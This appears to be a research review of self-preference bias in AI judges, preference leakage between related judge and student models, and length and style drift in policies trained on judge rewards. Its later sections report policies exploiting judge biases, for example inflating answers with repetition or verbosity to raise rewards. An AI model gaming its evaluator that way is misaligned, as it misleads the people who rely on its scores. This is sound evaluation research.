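| Judge | Own answer is better | Picks own answer when worse | Picks own answer when better | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 90% | 86% | 95% | +4 points |
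| Coin flip | 10% | 50% | 50% | +40 points |

The strong model nearly always prefers its own answer when that answer is wrong, but it is rarely wrong. The coin flip appears heavily biased, despite having no preference, because it picks a weak model's answers half the time. The smallest Qwen model's result could therefore come largely from an inability to judge.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also found evidence that style affects self-preference. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" style, which reduced Llama-3.1-8B's bias from 18.7 to 7.2 points. This is consistent with the familiarity explanation, but also with the recognition explanation if the judge recognizes its own text by style.

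### Errors on hard questions

Even when answers can be checked, a judge's mistakes can look like self-preference. A judge is most likely to misjudge other models' answers to the questions it failed to solve itself, which are also the questions where its own answers are wrong. Roytburg and colleagues argue that this accounts for most of the self-preference reported in earlier studies.

One audit method starts with questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer. It measures the probability that the judge picks its own answer over the reference, then replaces that answer with another model's answer that also lost to the reference and measures again. If the judge is equally likely to pick the replacement, its error has nothing to do with authorship. The difference between the two probabilities estimates the judge's preference for its own text.

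| Judge and task | Probability of picking its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Gemma-2-9B, open-ended instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. In a reproduction of the experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 was less likely to pick an inferior summary if it had written the summary itself than if another model had. This weakens the case that self-recognition explains self-preference in the setting where they found the two to be correlated.

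The reductions varied widely between judges. The average on mathematics was 98.8%, but this includes reductions of more than 100% for judges whose scores became negative. Those offset the result for Qwen2.5-72B, which still had an excess of 20 points, though on only 20 questions. Large models often kept a clear preference for their own answers, so the critique weakens the evidence for self-preference but does not eliminate it.

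The control also has a weakness on open-ended tasks, where the replacement can be much better or worse than the judge's own answer even though both lost to the reference. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by comparing the overall win rates of the judges and the replacement models, which were strongly correlated (0.85). They got similar results when they used only replacements with the same wrong answer or from models of similar ability.

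The control may remove too much to be a good predictor of drift. If a judge favours familiar wording, it may also favour a replacement written by a model with similar training. The subtraction then cancels part of the preference, even though a policy could still score higher by using familiar wording.

Studies also disagree on whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and that models trained to produce long chains of reasoning showed the least. Using the control, Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step prompts had inconsistent effects and often made Qwen models more biased.

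### Rubrics and answers of equal quality

Later audits are relevant to the critique but don't settle it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measures how often a judge marks a criterion as met when the answer fails it. The paper divides this error rate on the judge's own answers by the rate on answers from unrelated models, so a ratio above 1 indicates self-preference.

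| Judge | Following instructions | Programming | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

A program can check the criteria for instructions and programming, so vague wording cannot explain the high programming ratios. Problem difficulty might explain part of them. When GPT-5's own code fails a test, the problem is probably hard for GPT-5, whereas weaker models also fail tests on easy problems, where GPT-5 can spot the mistake. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains when they control for difficulty, but the ratio of 20 compares failures on different problems, so it does not measure the effect of authorship alone. GPT-5's ratio for instructions is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval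 from 0.48 to 2.53.

The medical criteria come from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, and include subjective matters such as tone. The standard was the majority vote of a panel of five judges. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy, and stronger for faults that an answer should avoid than for qualities it should have. GPT-5 rated its own total score about 4 points out of 100 higher than the panel did.

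On the instruction-following task, self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparisons than when judges checked criteria or gave single scores. An audit of pairwise verdicts may therefore overstate the bias in a training run that uses a rubric. A majority vote among judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for quality by using pairs of answers that were about equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer out of 10, and the researchers kept pairs whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25. For each of 20 judges, they measured how often it picked its own answer both when that answer was shown first and when it was shown second. They then subtracted how often the judge did the same for a designated answer when neither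 answer was its own.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of these pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a bias of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.23. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had a bias close to zero. Anyone training a model on a judge's feedback therefore has to measure the direction of that judge's self-preference first.

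The design of Yang and colleagues' baseline does not support their claim that it also removes general preferences for style or length. The baseline includes each pair of other models' answers twice, with a different answer designated each time, so on average it equals half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, whatever the judge's tastes. A judge that likes lists and writes more of them than other models would still appear to favour itself. The researchers also report that having judges compare answers on five separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

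### Authorship labels

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made each one. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

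Some judges scored their own selections much higher than those of other models. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues corrected for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. After this, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

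Next, the researchers told each judge, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either its own or another language model's. The "own" label produced scores 0.43 points higher on average than the "other" label, and the true author made no significant difference. For six of the ten judges, the "own" label raised scores above the unlabelled level and the "other" label lowered them. In a second test, with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points out of 10 but slightly lowered the feasibility score.

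Chae and colleagues see the unlabelled result as evidence against familiarity as an explanation, because each judge should have found its own selections the most familiar. But this is a weak test of the perplexity explanation, because all the models chose from the same sentences and so couldn't produce the distinctive wording that lowers perplexity. The labelled results show that information about authorship can change a score, but not that judges can work out who wrote ordinary text without being told.

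### What each explanation predicts for training

If a judge favours familiar text, the policy should move toward wording that the judge finds probable, whoever first wrote it. Suppose that all answers have the same quality and length, and that the judge adds a bonus proportional to the log of an answer's probability under the judge. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the best policy is then

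trained probability ∝ starting probability × (judge's probability)^k

where k is larger when the bonus is strong and the penalty is weak. If the policy starts out equally likely to give two answers, the judge gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and k is 1, training shifts the policy to 67% and 33%.

Training a model on its own judgments also concentrates probability on the answers it already favors. If it starts with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two answers, training makes them proportional to their squares, 0.36 and 0.16, or 69% and 31%. The policy's output therefore becomes more predictable than the judge's normal output. A classifier trained to identify the judge's text could miss this, so researchers should also measure the perplexity of the policy's answers under the judge. In a judge swap, each policy's text should become more predictable under the judge used to train it than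 under the other judge.

If a judge gives a fixed bonus to text it identifies as its own, the bonus changes the advantages in a GRPO group only when the judge recognizes some of the answers but not all. Suppose the bonus is 0.2 and the policy writes eight answers. If the judge recognizes two, their scores rise by 0.15 relative to the group mean, while those of the other six fall by 0.05. The bonus can therefore move the policy toward the judge only if some of the policy's answers already resemble the judge's text. This is most likely when the two models are related or the policy has learned from the judge's outputs, as in preference leakage.

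An authorship label in the judge's prompt has no such effect if every answer gets the same label, because the bonus cancels out within the group. Labels could still distort a preference dataset that combines answers from several models and names their sources.

If the judge favours its own text only because that text is better, the policy may come to write like the judge as it improves. A classifier would then detect a change in style even though the policy was not exploiting the judge. If the judge makes errors on hard questions, the policy can be rewarded for wrong answers without becoming more like the judge. This risk is greatest when the judge and the policy fail on the same questions, as they often would when a model judges itself.

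| Explanation | Expected change in the policy | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | More text that the judge finds probable | Perplexity under the training judge and under a different judge |
| Recognition | More text like the judge's, if some answers already resemble it | A classifier that identifies the judge's text |
| Real quality | Better answers, perhaps in the judge's style | Reference reward or human ratings |
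| Errors on hard questions | More wrong answers that the judge accepts | Questions with checkable answers |

The reference reward is less reliable when familiarity causes the preference, because its judges may also find the wording familiar. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model family for evaluation, but warns that the preference may persist because different models learn from overlapping text.

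## Preference leakage between related judges and students

If a judge favours its own wording, it may also favour a model that learned to write from its text. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three roles. A data generator writes answers to prompts, a student learns to imitate those answers, and a judge evaluates the student. Preference leakage occurs when the judge's relation to the generator leads it to rate the student higher than an equally capable but unrelated judge would.

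The paper considers three relations between the generator and the judge. They can be the same model. One can inherit from the other, meaning that developers fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's outputs. They can also belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT, which usually share much of their design and training data. All three are common because developers want a strong model both to write their data and to grade the results, and often use the same one.

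### The preference leakage score

The score needs two models that each teach a student and then judge a contest between the two students. For each student, it compares the win rate from its own teacher with the average of its win rates from both judges:

excess = (win rate from own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

A student's excess is the percentage by which its win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two judges. The preference leakage score is the mean of the two students' excesses. If each judge gives its own student 60% of wins, each student wins 60% under its teacher and 40% under the other judge, for an average of 50%. Each student's excess is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%, so the score is 20%.

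In one of the paper's comparisons, GPT-4o's student won 55.1% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge and 36.8% with Gemini 1.5. The first figure is 19.9% above the average of the two. Gemini's student won 63.2% with Gemini as the judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o, so its win rate with its own teacher was 16.9% above the average. The score is the mean of these two excesses, 18.4%.

When the students are evenly matched and there are no ties, the score equals the gap, in percentage points, between the win rates the two judges give the same student. In the 60% example, that gap is 20 points, although each judge is only 10 points from an even split. A given gap produces a higher score when one student is much stronger. If a student wins 95% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 85% when the other judge does, the gap is 10 points but the score is 28%.

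The score includes no human verdicts or other standard of quality, so it cannot show which judge is wrong. Suppose a GPT-4o judge gives GPT-4o's student 60% of wins and a Gemini judge gives it 40%. If people would give it 40%, the Gemini judge is accurate, and if they would give it 50%, the judges are each off by 10 points, but the score is 20% in both cases. If both judges gave the student 60%, the score would be zero, even if the student deserved only 50%. A positive score can also reflect a reasonable difference in taste. For example, one judge may prefer answers with caveats and include them in its own answers, so its student learns to do the same.

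### Which judges favour their students

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers, which produced six students. They used versions of the two models without instruction tuning, because tuning data may already contain text from other language models.

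The three generators then compared the students' answers on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions. A further experiment added Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the average score over the two benchmarks.

| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
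| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

When two students are evenly matched, a score of 23.6% means that each judge gives its own student about 62% of wins and the other student 38%. The researchers resampled the Arena-Hard questions to test the first three pairs for statistical significance. The scores for the two pairs with Gemini were clearly above zero, but the score for the GPT-4o and Llama pair was not.

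The exact figures are less certain. On Arena-Hard, the score for Llama and Gemini with Mistral students was 7.4% in the significance test but 13.1% in the main results. When the researchers reworded the judges' prompt, the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini rose from 28.7% to 38.7%.

Most of the leakage among the first three pairs seems to come from Gemini. If each judge favoured its own student by a fixed amount and a pair's score were the sum of the two amounts, the Mistral results would imply about 20 points for Gemini, 4 for GPT-4o and −4 for Llama. The Qwen results would imply 24, 4 and −2. The near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama could therefore come from two small biases that cancel. Human verdicts on 100 AlpacaEval questions suggest the same ranking, with Gemini the most biased toward its students and Llama the least.

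The results for Claude do not fit this sum. With the Mistral students, Claude's bias would have to be about +7 points when paired with GPT-4o and −8 when paired with Gemini. How much a judge favours its own student probably also depends on the other student in the comparison.

Other audits also found little or no such bias in Llama judges. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own answers.

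### Closeness of the relation

To compare the three relations, Li and colleagues used only Mistral students taught by GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between generator and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator is the judge's own student, with the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator is the judge's own student, with new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (judges: GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 8.9% |
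| Same family, different series (judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a student trained on the judge's text wrote the data for a new student. The extra step barely reduced the leakage. A developer who uses an open model to write training data could therefore introduce leakage from an earlier model whose text was used to train the open one, and may not know about that earlier model.

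Noise may also explain part of the drop in the last row, since random verdicts would bring the score to zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are weaker judges, and in Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict in both answer orders for fewer than half of the pairs.

Judges can also inherit preferences from the models whose answers they grade. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, describes smaller judges that learn from a stronger model's evaluations and come to prefer that model's answers.

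*Who Judges Matters* tested the effect of a shared model family without using student models. It compared how often a model's answers won under a judge from the same family with how often they won under judges from three other families. The difference ranged from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaged 6.7. On a subset of pairs where two human annotators agreed, adding the human verdict to the statistical model hardly changed the estimated family effect. Quality differences that people could see are therefore unlikely to explain the effect.

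Belonging to the same family still does not reliably predict whether a particular judge will favour a particular model's answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-5 favoured answers from an older GPT-4 model by 11.0 points, while GPT-4o-mini disfavoured the same model's answers by 7.0 points.

### Student size and the share of synthetic data

Li and colleagues also trained students of different sizes on the GPT-4o and Gemini data. Smaller students generally had higher scores, but the differences were modest.

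| Student family | Smallest model | Largest model | Highest score in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | 26.8% (1B) | 23.4% (8B) | 26.8% (1B) |
| Qwen-2.5 | 31.1% (0.5B) | 27.9% (14B) | 35.4% (3B) |
| Qwen-3 | 31.8% (0.6B) | 25.6% (14B) | 31.8% (0.6B) |

The paper suggests that small models may learn mainly the features that recur throughout the data, such as format. This would make leakage unlike ordinary test contamination, which tends to be worse in large models because they memorize more.

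In another experiment, GPT-4o or Gemini wrote 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the 30,000 training examples, and the rest came from people or a mixture of other models. The score rose with the share written by the judge, and there was no clear threshold below which leakage disappeared.

### Training on a judge's text and on its verdicts

These students were trained only to imitate text, without using the judge's verdicts. Their scores are therefore further audit evidence of a bias in the judge, not evidence that models drift toward it. Another experiment in the paper did use the verdicts.

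Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on instruction data written by people. They then collected two answers to each of a set of UltraFeedback prompts and had GPT-4o mark the better answer in each pair. Gemini did the same for a second dataset. The prompt told both judges to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. Li and colleagues then used DPO to train one policy on each set of verdicts, starting from the same model. The names of two models on the lead author's Hugging Face page suggest that each dataset had 30,000 examples.

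The researchers also tested in-context learning, in which the model sees four of the generator's answers in its prompt but is not trained on them.

| Method | What comes from GPT-4o or Gemini | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | The answers to imitate | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| DPO | The choice between two answers | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| In-context learning | Four examples in the prompt | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

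The DPO experiment swapped the judge but kept the policies' starting point and training method the same. It is the paper's only direct test of whether a judge's verdicts move a policy toward that judge's preferences. If the two policies were evenly matched, the average of 5.2% means that each judge gave about 52.6% of wins to the policy trained on its verdicts. This is in the expected direction but well below the 62% for SFT.

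The evidence is thin. It comes from one pair of judges and one starting model, and that pair had the highest leakage for Mistral students under SFT. The choice of benchmark questions probably doesn't explain the Arena-Hard score of 7.7%, because it is similar to the 7.4% that passed the significance test for Llama and Gemini, but it might explain the AlpacaEval score of 2.7%. Neither result accounts for chance differences between training runs.

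Even a reliable positive score would not show that the policies had acquired a bias. DPO is meant to move a policy toward its judge's choices, so if two judges disagree for any reason, including a legitimate difference in priorities, successful training should make each policy do better with its own judge. The score also does not show whether a particular feature, such as length, moved toward a judge's known bias.

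The gap between SFT and DPO has several possible causes. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on pairs led to less memorization than SFT. SFT also transfers much more information from the generator, since an example may contain hundreds of words it wrote, while a DPO example contains only its choice between two answers. When both judges make the same choice, the example doesn't make the policies differ. If they agreed on 75% of pairs, only 25% of the data would differ.

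The starting models differed too, because the DPO policies had already learned from human-written answers and the SFT students had not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. It also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning such as GRPO, where a small preference could build up over many rounds, or a penalty for moving away from the starting policy could keep it small.

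The experiment did not combine the two stages, but a developer might well use one model both to write the SFT data and to judge the later reinforcement learning. The policy would then start with a style that the judge overrates, and training would favour that style whenever only some answers in a GRPO group had it. The judge could therefore strengthen the inherited style or keep it from fading, even if its verdicts alone would rarely have created it.

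### What the judge responds to

Judges do not seem able to identify their students' answers. When Li and colleagues showed them a single answer and asked whether their student had written it, GPT-4o was right 41.0% of the time, Gemini 53.2% and Llama 41.8%. When choosing between two answers, they were right 52.0%, 44.2% and 29.8% of the time. The paper describes these results as close to random guessing. But Llama's 29.8% is well below the 50% expected from guessing on that test, so it may have been consistently choosing the wrong answer.

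The students' answers still contained clear traces of their teachers. A classifier built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, identified which of three students had written an answer with 82.4% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing. A judge may therefore respond to features of its student's text without being able to identify its source. This fits the familiarity explanation for self-preference better than the idea that judges favour text because they recognise it as their own.

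*Who Judges Matters* provides more evidence for familiarity as an explanation. On average, judges gave each token in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave to tokens in other families' answers. Adding this difference to the statistical model reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%. The researchers do not treat this as proof that familiarity causes the preference, because a third factor could make a text both more predictable and more highly rated.

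Li and colleagues tried to identify the features involved by having Qwen-3-8B rewrite the students' answers. Each rewrite was meant to remove one kind of feature while keeping the meaning. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge because the older model was no longer available.

| Pair of judges | Original answers | Style removed | Format removed | Wording changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Gemini | 17.5% | 9.0% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
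| Llama and Gemini | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| GPT and Llama | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 2.4% |

For GPT and Gemini, removing style or format cut the leakage score by almost half, but changing only the wording cut it by more than a third. Some of the reduction may therefore come from having one model rewrite everything, which makes the two students' answers more alike. The results for Llama and Gemini are better evidence that style and format contribute to leakage, because changing the wording had almost no effect. In both pairs, at least half of the leakage remained whichever feature the rewriting removed.

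Leakage also depended on the task. It was lowest for mathematics and higher for writing and programming. Writing and programming questions can have many acceptable answers, so a judge's preferences have more influence on its verdict.

Preference leakage can also come from shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had models judge answers with known solutions and found that they overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company or family. A judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a right one will accept it from any model, so a student that has learned its teacher's errors could benefit even if its style were completely different.

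### Correcting the verdicts

Li and colleagues tested several corrections on pairs of answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 was the judge, and each pair included an answer from a related student, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. Their measure, called error bias, uses the human verdicts as the standard:

error bias = P(judge picks the favoured side, when people preferred the other) − P(judge picks the other, when people preferred the favoured side)

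If the judge made both kinds of mistake equally often, the error bias would be zero. It started at 17.8 points.

| Correction | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against self-preference | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One fixed adjustment for all verdicts | 20.7 |
| Adjustment based on similar examples | 7.3 |

The last method, contextual calibration, estimates the judge's bias on held-out examples similar to the current one and adjusts the verdict accordingly. It was the only correction with a large benefit. Using it throughout a training run would be harder, because the policy's answers change and the held-out examples would have to be updated to stay similar to them.

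Error bias is Wataoka and colleagues' measure of self-preference expressed in terms of mistakes, so errors in the human labels can again make even a perfect judge appear biased. An appendix describes the pairs as comparing GPT-4's own answers with those of its students. If that is correct, part of the 17.8 points would be ordinary self-preference.

### Leaderboards and later tests

Li and colleagues looked for leakage in public rankings by comparing AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model judges the answers, with LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where people vote. The three Vicuna models, which were trained on GPT outputs, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena, and the GPT-4 judge itself ranked one place higher. These shifts are weak evidence of leakage because they are small for a comparison of about 40 models, and the two leaderboards also use different questions.

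Two tests from 2026 found no sign of favouritism, although neither repeated the original experiment. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) evaluated an AI coach for dental hygiene. The researchers trained two students on data from Claude, first with 1,000 examples and then with the full dataset, and compared the scores from Claude Sonnet 5.5 with those from GPT-6.1 Sol. If Claude favoured models trained on its text, its scores should have risen relative to GPT's as the training data grew. None of the measures changed in the predicted direction for both students. The test would miss leakage that was already present after 1,000 examples, which might be enough to teach a student Claude's style.

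*Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026) tested whether a judge favours models from its own family by replacing a GPT judge with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Both judges ranked the five systems in the same order, and the GPT judge did not favour answers written by GPT. However, the judges compared answers with a reference solution, which leaves much less room for stylistic preferences than the open-ended questions in AlpacaEval.

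Some researchers already choose judges to avoid leakage. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of small models trained on larger models' outputs, used a panel of three judges from outside the teacher's and student's model families. The panel also graded summaries against the full source article, because grading them against the teacher's answer would have rewarded imitation. In a training experiment, the same exclusion would mean choosing reference judges unrelated to both the training judge and the models that wrote the policy's SFT data. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that agreement between models with a shared history may reflect what they inherited rather than independent judgment.

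## Training runs: do length, format and tone move toward the judge's known tastes?

Policies trained on a judge's feedback usually write longer answers, often at least twice as long. This is expected, because many of the judges tested in the audits favour length. But growth alone is weak evidence that the judge caused it. Experiments that limit length during training, or change only the judge, are more informative. Researchers have rarely counted lists and headings before and after training, or measured tone.

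### Before-and-after comparisons

In an early example, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the model being trained judged its own answers. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and examples of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and rated each answer out of 5 three times. The researchers averaged the ratings, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The new model wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

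The model's average answer to the AlpacaEval questions grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 after one round of this training and 2,552 after two. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4% over the same rounds. The researchers themselves also preferred the later models to the SFT baseline by growing margins in a blind test on 50 instructions.

Neither comparison corrected for length, and the paper notes that length may have contributed to the results. On tests with fixed answers, where length alone does not raise the score, the model's results mostly stayed flat or got slightly worse. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. But the training prompts had little to do with mathematics, so these results do not show that the extra text was padding.

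The paper does not measure this judge's preference for length. The judge's instructions also awarded points for covering "a substantial portion" of the question and for answering "directly and comprehensively", so some of the growth in length may be what the researchers asked for.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applied the same idea to the individual steps of mathematical solutions. Over successive rounds, its 72-billion-parameter models wrote fewer but longer steps. Because the judge evaluated each step, this fits a preference for length, but the models may also have learned to do more work in each step.

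Longer answers did not account for all of the improvement in Lee and colleagues' main experiments. But on another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither AI feedback nor human feedback clearly improved on the SFT model after a correction for length.

### How much of the reward gain is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) divided the gain from training into a part due to length and a part due to everything else. They trained Llama-7B policies with PPO on three datasets, using reward models fitted to preference data instead of prompted judges.

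| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Tokens before training | Tokens after training | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human ratings of answers to questions | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | Votes on a technical question site | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | Dialogue that a model wrote to be good or bad | 59 | 94 | 27% |

The last column comes from sorting answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing average rewards before and after training within each bin. If the average reward rises by 1.0 but answers of the same length gain only 0.2, then 20% of the improvement is not explained by length. The WebGPT figure is the least certain, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the lengths overlapped more and the share not explained by length was 15%.

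Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. On the other two datasets, the length-only policy did one percentage point better than the policy trained on the reward model.

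The evaluators in these comparisons were OpenAI models, which may favor long answers, but that preference can't fully explain the results. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the average WebGPT answer had 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained for length won 56% with 118 tokens. Training for length had also changed something else that the evaluators favored. The researchers suspect that the penalty for diverging from the starting policy ruled out repetition, so the policy lengthened its answers with more descriptive text.

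### Training with length held down

If longer answers were better, a policy prevented from writing more should improve less. Several experiments test this by adding length control to an otherwise similar training run.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the self-rewarding method with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The paper attributes the growth in answer length in earlier runs to the judge's length bias, but it cites previous work for this and does not measure the bias. To counter the bias, it treats answers with similar scores as equally good. The shortest answer near the top of the score range is preferred, and the longest answer near the bottom is rejected. A parameter sets how much of the range counts as "near". If the scores run from 3.6 to 4.6 and the parameter is 0.4, answers scoring at least 4.2 can be preferred and answers scoring at most 4.0 can be rejected.

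The researchers varied this parameter in the fourth and last round. The self-rewarding model's answers averaged 1,967 characters before that round.

| Length control in the last round | Characters after the round | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,063 | 36.1% | 34.7% |
| 0.1 | 2,005 | 35.4% | 35.5% |
| 0.3 | 1,806 | 32.0% | 35.8% |

When the model's answers got shorter, its raw win rate fell four points but its length-controlled win rate did not fall. GPT-4 was the evaluator for both, so the length-controlled figure depends on how well the length correction works. The experiment also can't identify the judge's bias, because a rule that favours short answers would shorten the model's answers under any judge. It does show that DPO need not lengthen answers when the preference pairs favour shorter ones.

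Training a model on its own judgments can also increase its position bias as a judge. *Meta-Rewarding* gives the model a third role, comparing two of its own verdicts, and trains it on these comparisons too. After one round, the model chose the verdict shown first in 68.1% of comparisons, up from 43.9%, even though the researchers had presented every pair in both orders and adjusted for position.

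*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the clearest example of training that added useless length. It used a learned reward model to rank answers from the 7-billion-parameter model being trained. After three rounds without a length penalty, the answers were almost three times as long as GPT-4's and contained meaningless repetition. Their length-controlled win rate was 12%, far below their raw win rate. With the penalty, the answers did not get significantly longer.

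*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found the same growth in a newer model trained with GRPO. On Arena-Hard questions, Qwen3-8B's average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. When the researchers rescaled the rewards to discourage length, the average barely changed, at 1,178 tokens, while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, matching or beating standard GRPO. Most of the extra text was therefore not needed for the improvement, at least as measured by the benchmark's own model judge.

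Some researchers now build a length penalty into the reward from the start. In *Read Before You Use* (2026), a GPT-OSS-20B judge compares each answer with a reference answer and gives it a score between 0 and 1. The training code subtracts up to 0.5 from that score if the answer is more than twice as long as the reference. For a 20-word reference, the penalty is zero up to 40 words, 0.25 at 60 words and 0.5 from 80 words on. Such penalties probably improve the policy, but they also hide how training on the judge's score alone would have changed the length of its answers.

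### Swapping the source of the reward

Singhal and colleagues come closest to testing whether a measured preference for length predicts the direction of drift. In their preference data, the longer answer was preferred somewhat more than half the time. They removed pairs until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often at each difference in length, then trained a new reward model.

On Stack, balancing the data lowered the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same question from 0.55 to −0.09. Training with the original reward model lengthened the policy's answers from 203 to 257 tokens, while training with the new one shortened them to 148. The model evaluators preferred the shorter answers to the longer ones 57% of the time. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation (from 0.67 to 0.62), and answers still grew from 59 to 82 tokens. In both cases, the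 correlation predicted whether answers would get longer or shorter.

The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the balanced Stack model also agreed less often with the held-out preferences (61.9%, down from 70%). On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than chance, and the paper reports no policy trained on it. The reward models were also small fitted models, whose biases come directly from their training data, so the result may not apply to prompted judges.

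*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) compared rewards for GRPO training. A 3-billion-parameter generative reward model gave higher scores to longer answers. By step 60, the policy trained on it was writing 1,024 tokens, the most the setup allowed. The policy trained on PrefBERT, the paper's own scoring model, did not lengthen its answers in this way.

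Human raters marked down the first policy for verbosity, although their rankings otherwise largely matched a model judge's. This makes it a case of exploitation and not just drift. However, the researchers noticed the link between reward and length during training rather than predicting it from an audit.

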